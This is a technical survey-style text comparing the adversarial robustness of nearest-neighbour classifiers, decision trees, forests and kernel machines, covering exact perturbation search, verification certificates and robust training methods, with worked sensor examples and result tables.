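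### The exact answer for one nearest neighbour

For a single nearest neighbour, exact search is much easier. Wang, Liu and colleagues take each stored point b of another class and find the shortest change δ that brings the input x at least as close to b as to every stored point a of the original class:

minimise ½‖δ‖², subject to δ · (b − a) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²)/2 for every a.

Each constraint is one of the bisecting planes from the theory of nearest neighbours. The objective is a convex quadratic and the constraints are linear, so software can solve the problem in polynomial time. The smallest perturbation is the shortest perturbation found over all choices of b.

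In the six-machine example, the input is again (0.46, 0.30), and the closest faulty machine is at (0.6, 0.6). The three healthy machines give three constraints:

- 0.2δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ ≥ 0.048, from (0.4, 0.4)
- 0.3δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ ≥ 0.022, from (0.3, 0.1)
- 0.4δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ ≥ 0.021, from (0.2, 0.3)

The shortest change that meets all three is (0.12, 0.12), with length 0.170. For the other two faulty machines, the distances to the bisecting planes give lower bounds of 0.177 and 0.346 on the length of the change. Both bounds exceed 0.170, so there is no need to solve their programs.

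For each test image of a handwritten digit, about 54,000 stored images belong to other classes, and each gives a separate program. With this shortcut, which takes the closest images first and skips those that could not improve the answer, Wang, Liu and colleagues solved only 2.5 programs per test image on average.

Their exact results also show how much simpler attacks can overestimate the smallest change. Sitawarin and Wagner had suggested that the smallest change lies on a straight line from the input to a stored point of another class. In the sensor example, the best straight-line change has length 0.180, slightly more than the true minimum of 0.170. The gap was larger on handwritten digits.

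| Search | Average L2 length found |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | 1.49 |
| Gradient attack on a smooth approximation | 1.62 |
| Straight towards one of ten nearby images of another class | 1.76 |
| Straight towards the average image of another class | 4.56 |

For L∞, the quadratic programs become linear ones. With ε = 0.1, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier had an exact robust accuracy of 72.9% on handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network had at most 18.3%, although it was more accurate on unperturbed digits (98.9% against 96.6%). On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were much closer, at 21.8% for nearest neighbour and at most 18.2% for the network. The network's figures come from an attack, so the true gaps are at least this large.

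The 72.9% is also lower than the 78% that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured with transferred perturbations at five times the budget, so the transferred attack made nearest neighbours look much more robust than they are.

Using more neighbours multiplies the number of programs. To change a vote with k = 3, two stored points of the other class must be closer to the perturbed input than all but one stored point of the original class. If the other class has 5,000 stored points, there are about 12.5 million pairs to consider.

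### Trees and neighbours on the same data

Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to nearest neighbours, trees and forests, each of which divides the inputs into flat-sided regions and predicts a single class within each region. The search computes the distance from the input to every region with a different predicted class and keeps the smallest. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier or a single tree has few enough regions to search them all. For three-nearest-neighbour classifiers and forests, they checked only regions that contained nearby training points of another class, up to 50 regions for three neighbours and 100 for forests.

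They tested the search on nine two-class data sets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the average smallest L∞ change over 100 correctly classified inputs. For the three-nearest-neighbour classifier and for forests, it gives the lowest average found by any attack in the study, which is an upper limit on the true value.

| Data | One neighbour, exact | Tree, exact | Three neighbours, at most | Forest, at most |
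| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian credit | 0.151 | 0.070 | 0.278 | 0.364 |
| Breast cancer | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.204 | 0.383 |
| Forest cover type | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.108 | 0.214 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Dresses and sandals | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.096 | 0.133 |
| Half-moons | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.149 |
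| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.250 |

The single tree was more robust than the one-nearest-neighbour classifier on seven of the nine data sets. It was also more robust than the three-nearest-neighbour classifier on six, because its exact value on those six is higher than the upper limit for that classifier. The forest has the highest figure on all but one data set, but its true values could be much lower.

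Yang and colleagues also ran a query attack that needs only predicted labels. Under this attack, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier looked more robust than the tree on six of the nine data sets, but exact search reversed the order on four of those six. The query attack had overstated the smallest perturbation by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 for the tree and 1.4 to 4.8 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Nearest neighbours can therefore look more robust than trees because the attack works less well on nearest neighbours.

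The experiment probably favoured trees. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues limited them to a depth of five, which allows at most 32 leaves and therefore few thresholds. They also compressed each image to 25 features. The forest in the comparison of 2s and 6s had trees up to 22 levels deep and used all 784 pixels, so the results do not contradict each other. They show that the classifiers' ranking can depend on tree depth and how the data are represented.

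### Certificates for support vector machines

A Gaussian support vector machine has no flat-sided regions to search. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) instead uses abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that calculates with whole ranges of values at once. If the resulting range of scores is entirely positive or entirely negative, every input in the starting range gets the same decision.

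In the sensor example at γ = 10, suppose each reading of the seventh machine can change by up to 0.05 in either direction. The simplest version of the method computes the smallest possible contribution from each healthy machine and the largest from each faulty one. This gives a lower bound of 0.68 on the score, which proves that the decision is safe. The bound is below the true minimum of 0.84 because it assumes that the input can be as far as possible from every healthy machine and as near as possible to every faulty one at once. With changes of up to 0.10, the bound falls to −0.07 and the method is inconclusive, although the decision is safe for changes of up to about 0.12.

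The method loses precision whenever a calculation uses the same feature more than once. If x lies between −1 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2 instead of at 0. Ranzato and Zanella reduce this problem by recording how each intermediate result depends on each feature. They write an input range of 4 to 6 as 5 + e₁, where e₁ lies between −1 and 1, and keep e₁ as a symbol throughout the calculation. A single extra term collects the errors from multiplications and exponentials.

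They illustrate the difference with a two-feature machine that has a polynomial kernel. Simple ranges put its score between −9.2 and 12.7, which proves nothing. With the symbols, the score is

1.635 − 0.681e₁ + 0.001e₂ + 0.753e₃,

where e₃ is the error term. This can't fall below 0.20, so the decision is safe.

On handwritten digits, Gaussian kernels gave more certificates than linear or polynomial ones. Ranzato and Zanella also compared their support vector machine with two neural networks, using published results from DeepPoly, a tool for verifying such networks. The table shows the share of tested digits for which each tool proved that the decision could not change.

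| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian-kernel machine | Network with robust training | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 80% | 10% |

The kernel machine's figures hold against every attack within these budgets, which gradient and query tests cannot establish. The networks' true robustness may be higher than their figures, because DeepPoly can fail to prove that a safe decision is safe. The budgets are small for handwritten digits, and Wang, Liu and colleagues tested nearest neighbours at more than three times the largest budget here.

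Training on more images reduced the share of decisions that Ranzato and Zanella could certify. They suggest that the larger training sets caused overfitting. Another possible reason is that a machine with more support vectors has more terms in its score, so the errors in the ranges may build up.

### Certificates for several neighbours

*Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella, 2024) applies the same technique to nearest neighbours, computing with ranges of feature values. The page for the kNAVe verification tool, abstract-machine-learning's *Robustness Verification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, describes the output as a set containing every label that a perturbed input could receive, and possibly some that it could not. If the set contains only one label, the perturbation cannot change the decision.

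Ranges of distances give such a proof in the sensor example with k = 3 and changes of up to 0.05 per reading. Two healthy machines are always within 0.32 of the input, and two of the three faulty machines are always at least 0.39 away. At least two of the three nearest machines are therefore always healthy.

Extra labels in the set can make a safe decision look doubtful. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) removes this uncertainty by dividing the space of allowed inputs into smaller boxes and using a graph to work out the order in which training points can be closest. The method covers the whole space, so it can prove either that a decision is safe or that it isn't. Shakeel's thesis on the same approach, *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2025), reports verifying the robustness of more than 90% of samples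 in experiments that included seven standard robustness data sets. This percentage depends on the budget and the data, so it isn't enough to rank nearest neighbours against trees or kernel machines.

### Network traffic where forests held up

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, November 2026) used exact search on forests and reached the opposite conclusion from the digit experiment. Zaro trained four detectors to separate network attacks from benign traffic: a random forest, boosted trees, a convolutional network and a transformer adapted to tables. Zaro first attacked the tree models with transferred perturbations and queries, including a query attack that read the trees' thresholds and tried values on either side of them, but almost nothing worked.

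Zaro used the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to check whether these attacks had missed combinations of changes. The program searched for any allowed change that would make a detector miss a network attack, not necessarily the smallest. Zaro ran it on up to 200 flows from each attack family in each of five training runs. If the program had no solution, the detector was certain to detect the flow under every allowed change.

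| Detector | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, exact search | at least 99.8% detected | at least 98.8% |
| Boosted trees, exact search | at least 100.0% (rounded) | at least 99.3% |
| Transformer, strongest attack tried | at most 94.6% | at most 66.7% |
| Convolutional network, strongest attack tried | at most 90.9% | at most 18.7% |

The exact search found 55 successful changes over all runs and left 49 flows undecided. The trees' figures are guaranteed minimums for the flows tested, while the networks' figures are upper limits. The tree models were therefore clearly more robust than the neural networks in this setting.

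Five months earlier, Raj and colleagues had reported that a forest's accuracy on network traffic collapsed at a perturbation budget of 0.01. The two studies used different data and made different choices at almost every step.

| | Zaro | Raj and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features the attacker could change | 42 of 82 | all 30 |
| Flow identifiers, ports and timestamps | removed | kept |
| Scaling | logarithm, then standard deviation of 1 | standard deviation of 1 |
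| Decision | alarm threshold set for 1% false alarms | choice among twelve classes |

Neither study changed these choices one at a time, so any explanation of the different results is an inference. The most obvious explanation is that Zaro's forest could not use the identifiers and timestamps.

The restriction to 42 features may matter just as much. Zaro allowed changes to what an attacker's computer sends, such as packet sizes and timing, and to some overall flow statistics. The server's responses, the protocol fields and the TCP flags (markers that control a connection) stayed fixed. Zaro suggests, but did not check, that many of the trees' tests use these fixed features.

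The alarm threshold could also make evasion much harder. Suppose that 99% of benign flows receive fewer than 5 attack votes from a forest of 100 trees. A threshold set for 1% false alarms would then be 5 votes. To hide an attack that all 100 trees recognise, an attacker would have to change at least 96 votes. With the same forest under an ordinary majority rule, changing about half the votes would be enough.

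The budgets are hard to compare because the two studies scale features differently. With Zaro's logarithm, a change of 0.2 multiplies a typical feature by about 1.9. Without a logarithm, a given change adds the same amount to every flow. If flow durations have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a budget of 0.01 is 0.3 seconds, which barely changes a one-minute flow but makes a 0.01-second flow 31 times as long. A budget of 0.01 in Raj and colleagues' study could therefore be a larger change for some flows than 0.2 in Zaro's.

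Many of Zaro's perturbed flows could not have come from real traffic because related features no longer agreed. For example, the bytes per second might not match the total bytes and the duration. Zaro repeated the transferred, gradient and query attacks with eight such relations enforced, and the tree models' results barely changed. The detectors were much less reliable on attacks from families missing from their training data, so robustness to small changes did not carry over to new kinds of attack. On average, the forest detected 76.2% of these attacks and the boosted trees detected 40.2%.

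## Whether retraining changes the order

Most of the classifiers compared so far were trained in the ordinary way, without accounting for perturbations. If trees are fragile because ordinary training places thresholds in narrow gaps, choosing thresholds for the worst case should make them more robust. Robust training can therefore test that explanation as well as defend against perturbations. Distances below are L∞ unless otherwise stated.

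### Choosing a threshold for the worst case

Suppose eight machines have one sensor reading each. The healthy machines read 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.58, and the faulty ones 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.59, which separates the classes perfectly but is only 0.01 away from two of the readings.

The robust split rule of Chen and colleagues assumes that an attacker can move every reading by up to ε. Machines within ε of a threshold can end up on either side of it, while the others stay on the same side. The rule scores each threshold by the least favourable arrangement of these machines and picks the threshold with the best score. The table shows two thresholds at ε = 0.05.

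| | Threshold 0.59 | Threshold 0.44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that can change sides | 0.58 and 0.60 | none |
| Gini impurity, unperturbed | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gini impurity, worst case | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Correct, unperturbed | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Correct, worst case | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The rule therefore picks 0.44. An ordinary tree that started with this split would split the upper group again at 0.59 to isolate the healthy machine at 0.58. Under the robust rule, that second split gains nothing because an attacker can push this machine across the threshold to join the others.

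The rule also fixes the earlier example with three groups of machines, whose first readings are all within 0.01 of the ordinary threshold. At ε = 0.05 an attacker can make that split worthless, so under the rule the tree splits on the second reading instead, where the gaps are wide.

With 20 movable points there are about a million arrangements to check, so Chen and colleagues use shortcuts. For single trees, they look for the arrangement that makes the shares of the two classes sent left as close as possible, since a split with equal shares gives no information. For boosted trees, they check only the arrangements where no points move, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides, so they may miss the true worst case.

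The next table gives their results for features scaled from 0 to 1. Exact search supplied the average smallest harmful change.

| Model and data | ε in training | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Smallest change, ordinary → robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single tree, breast cancer | 0.3 | 94.2% → 94.8% | 0.173 → 0.463 |
| Single tree, diabetes | 0.2 | 74.7% → 68.8% | 0.060 → 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 0.2 | 92.9% → 98.6% | 0.096 → 0.358 |
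| Boosted trees, digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Boosted trees, cod-rna (genetics) | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| Boosted trees, ijcnn1 (competition data) | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |

The single trees are the clearest test of the explanation, because their depth limit stayed the same and only the rule for choosing splits changed. The smallest harmful perturbation became 2.7 to 3.7 times as large. The accuracy figures for these trees are less informative because the differences are only a few test examples, with a gain of four out of 70 on ionosphere and a loss of nine out of 154 on diabetes.

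On the 2s and 6s, where ordinary tree ensembles had been the least robust models, the smallest change needed to alter a prediction grew almost fivefold. Part of that increase could come from tree depth, which Chen and colleagues raised from 4 to 6. On ijcnn1 the increase was only 19%. If the classes are close together in every feature, the rule has no wide gap to use.

### Adversarial boosting

An earlier defence made a boosted tree model more robust in one norm but less robust in the others. Before adding each new tree, Kantchelian and colleagues altered all 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s to worsen the current model's predictions as much as possible, changing up to 28 of the 784 pixels by any amount. They then fitted the tree to the original and altered images together. Over 1,000 rounds, they used more than 11 million altered images. The model's test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%,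 a difference of one image, although it too needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4.

In L0, the hardened model appeared to overtake the Gaussian support vector machine in robustness, but this is uncertain because exact search on the hardened model had not finished after a day and the figures for both models are upper limits. In L1, L2 and L∞, the hardened model was less robust than the original boosted trees. This result is firmer because the search, though unfinished, had already found harmful changes smaller than the exact minimums for the original.

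Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the trees from the first rounds stay in the final model, even though they were not trained on the later perturbations. The choice of norm could also explain it. Moving a threshold does little against an attacker who can turn a blank pixel fully black, so the model has to rely on more pixels, and an L∞ attacker can change all of those slightly.

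### Boosted trees with a guarantee

The four-case shortcut only estimates the worst case. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) trained boosted trees on a bound that covers every perturbation within the budget.

They start with stumps, which are trees that ask one question. An L∞ budget lets each feature move independently, so the worst total score is the sum of the worst scores for each feature. For example, take the input (0.46, 0.30), a budget of 0.05 and three stumps that score +1 for healthy and −1 for faulty:

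- The first says "healthy" if the first reading is at most 0.50.
- The second says "healthy" if the first reading is above 0.43.
- The third says "healthy" if the second reading is at most 0.40.

Raising the first reading can change the first stump's output and lowering it can change the second's, but no single value changes both, so together they contribute at least 0. No allowed perturbation can change the third stump's output of +1. The total is therefore at least +1, and the decision cannot change.

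For deeper trees the exact calculation is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst score of each tree separately and add them up. The sum is a lower bound on the combined score, so a positive sum guarantees that the decision is safe. On the three stumps the sum would be −1, which doesn't show whether the decision is safe, because the method assumes that the first reading can rise and fall at once. In training, they choose each new tree to reduce the loss calculated from the lower bound.

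The resulting trees had a robust accuracy of at least 87.5% on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, 76.8% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 25.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. These figures were competitive with those of convolutional networks trained for provable robustness.

### What robust tree training costs

GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2021) also scores splits by their worst case. It finds the split with the best worst-case score at each node with little extra computation, so it doesn't need the four-case shortcut. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared GROOT with several other methods on six data sets. Each method had up to 48 hours per data set on one processor core for training, tuning and verification.

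GROOT forests and forests with a fast version of Chen and colleagues' rule gave the best accuracy for their training time, both with and without attack. Some slower methods did not finish on the larger data sets. But the forests that did well for their training time typically took a long time to verify with exact search.

Gerlach and colleagues set the budget for each data set by finding the ε at which an ordinary forest loses a tenth of its accuracy. On the larger or more complex data sets, forests with deeper trees reached that point at a smaller ε. The number of trees made little difference once there were enough of them. Depth may partly explain why forests with 22 levels did badly on the 2s and 6s while trees limited to five levels did well elsewhere.

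### Retraining on perturbed copies

Adding perturbed examples to the training set is simpler than changing the split rule, but the results are less consistent. In July 2026 Rajhans and Khawarev ran the random-search Square Attack on forests and boosted trees at ε = 0.3 standard deviations. They enlarged the training set by 25% with altered copies and then retrained.

On phishing addresses, retraining raised the boosted trees' robustness index (average accuracy up to ε = 0.3) under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered their unperturbed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720, so the boosted trees overtook it by 0.035. That difference could be chance, since two measurements of the same ordinary forest had given 0.793 and 0.769.

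On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, the forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, while its accuracy on unperturbed inputs fell by 0.7 points. It still classified only 7% of inputs correctly at ε = 0.3. The boosted trees' index rose by 0.075. The gains may be uneven partly because the copies are aimed at the old model's thresholds, and the new model's thresholds can still fall in other narrow gaps.

The fully connected network in the same study gained 0.08 to 0.12 from retraining on gradient-sign perturbations, but lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The perturbed copies used to retrain it had ε = 0.05, a sixth of the ε used for the trees, so the gains are not directly comparable.

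### Removing training points

Changing the training set can alter a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no thresholds to adjust. Adversarial pruning, introduced by Yang and colleagues, removes the fewest training points needed to ensure that any two remaining points from different classes are at least 2r apart.

With r = 0.05, the healthy machine at 0.58 and the faulty one at 0.60 are the only pair among the eight that is too close, so deleting either leaves no pair too close. Deleting the healthy machine moves the one-neighbour boundary from 0.59 to 0.45, and the classifications of all seven remaining machines then withstand changes of 0.05. However, the classifier now wrongly labels the deleted machine as faulty.

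For two classes, a standard graph algorithm connects every pair of points that are too close and finds the smallest set whose deletion removes every connection. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that suitable nearest-neighbour and kernel-vote classifiers trained on the pruned data approach the best possible robust accuracy as the amount of data grows, even when the classes overlap. The proof does not cover support vector machines.

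By contrast, adding perturbed copies to the training data made one-neighbour classifiers less robust on eight of the nine data sets that Yang and colleagues tested. Each copy probably lands close to points of the other class, which narrows the gap between the classes, so a smaller perturbation can change a prediction.

Pruning the data also works for trees, so Yang and colleagues could train both classifiers on the same pruned data, with r = 0.3. The table shows the average smallest harmful change after pruning, calculated from the original distances and the factors by which each defence increased them. All the underlying searches were exact.

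| Data | One neighbour, pruned | Tree, pruned | Tree, robust splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian credit | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Breast cancer | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Forest cover type | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Dresses and sandals | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Fourclass | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Half-moons | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
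| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Retraining changed the distances a great deal but had little effect on which classifier was more robust. Before any defence, the decision tree was more robust than the one-nearest-neighbour classifier on seven of the nine data sets. The tree was more robust on the same seven after pruning, and on six with robust splitting.

These averages cover only inputs that the classifier gets right, so they don't show how much the defences reduce accuracy. A classifier that gave every input the same label would look perfectly robust, because its decision would never change. Pruning with r = 0.3 could push a model towards giving most inputs the same label, because it requires points of different classes to be at least 0.6 apart when most features run from 0 to 1.

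### Learning a safer distance

Another option is to keep all the training points and change how the classifier measures distance. Touza's November 2026 method learns a weight for each feature that can vary from one region to another. Its training objective rewards a wide relative gap between the nearest point of the same class and the nearest point of another class.

The method has the distance guarantee described earlier, but scaling up the distances does not enlarge the guaranteed radius. If the two nearest distances are 0.4 and 1.0, multiplying all distances by ten widens the gap from 0.6 to 6, but every distance also changes ten times as fast when the input moves, so the radius stays at 0.3.

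The learned distance lost more accuracy than ordinary Euclidean distance even under random noise, which is a much milder test than a chosen perturbation. In tests on 13 data sets with noise of half a standard deviation, it lost 5.8 points and Euclidean distance lost 3.8. Touza attributes the larger loss to the number of neighbours. The learned distances usually worked best with k = 1, compared with a median of 6 for Euclidean distance, and a single neighbour is more sensitive to noise. Removing the gap term from the objective lowered accuracy under noise by a further half point.

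### Penalising the slope of a kernel machine

For kernel machines, Yadav and colleagues use the same straight-line estimate as the gradient-sign perturbation, in which a budget of ε changes the score by about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, or ε times the sum of its absolute slopes. For two classes, training minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The first term is the logistic loss and the last is the usual regularisation. The middle term favours a score that is nearly flat around the training points. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. However, the solution uses the kernel's derivatives at each training point as well as its values, so each 784-pixel training image needs 785 coefficients instead of one.

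The seventh machine from the earlier sensor example shows how rough the estimate can be. At γ = 10 its score has slopes of −7.6 and −2.5, so the penalty at ε = 0.05 is 0.51. Adding this to the loss of 0.22 gives 0.72 after rounding, but the true worst-case loss is 0.36. The formula treats a fall of 1 in the score as a rise of 1 in the loss, but the loss rises more slowly when the input is safely on the correct side. The formula can also underestimate the loss if the score becomes steeper a short distance from the training point, so the method gives no certificate.

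Yadav and colleagues retrained Gaussian kernel logistic regression with a multiclass version of the method, using perturbation budgets of 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST. Retraining made the model more robust on all three datasets. Making it misclassify a typical image took a larger change than for any other model in their pointwise comparison, including neural networks trained against the same budgets. On Fashion-MNIST, however, its accuracy on unperturbed images was the lowest of 13 models, below the 87.0% it achieved without retraining.

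Training took about 86,000 seconds (one day), compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary version and 12 minutes for a robustly trained LeNet. The results need checking with attacks that do not use gradients, because a penalty on the gradient could cause gradient masking. They also do not extend to support vector machines, because the method needs a smooth loss and the hinge loss that defines a support vector machine has a corner.

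### Does the original order survive?

In the motor-bearing experiment, nearest neighbours and the kernel machine were the most robust, followed by the neural network, the tree and the forest. Robust training can reverse parts of that order. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, Andriushchenko and Hein's robustly trained boosted trees kept at least 76.8% accuracy, while exact search reduced an ordinary one-neighbour classifier to 21.8%. The trees also compare well with ordinary kernel machines such as Laplacian kernel logistic regression, which kept at most 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 8/255, a perturbation limit less than a third as large.

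These comparisons favour the trees, because only the trees were trained for robustness. The comparisons show that the training method can matter more than the type of classifier, but they do not show which type would be most robust if all were trained that way.

Where both sides did have robust training, the evidence covers only some of the pairs:

- **Nearest neighbours and trees.** Yang and colleagues found trees ahead on most data sets, both before and after pruning.
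- **Kernel machines and neural networks.** Yadav and colleagues found kernel logistic regression ahead on three sets of small greyscale images.
- **Nearest neighbours and neural networks.** In the breast-tumour test by Zhang, Peng and Yang, two robust nearest-neighbour methods made more errors under attack than two robustly trained networks.

None of these studies compares a robustly trained kernel machine with a robustly trained tree or forest. Yadav and colleagues leave the comparison with boosted trees on tabular data to future work. None of the studies trains all five types on the same data, with the same norm and budget, and reports unperturbed accuracy alongside robustness. The motor-bearing data would be a good place to start. If the forest's low score there came from narrow gaps, retraining it with a robust split rule at ε = 0.05 should raise its F1 score from 0.83 to much closer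 to the 0.99 of nearest neighbours.
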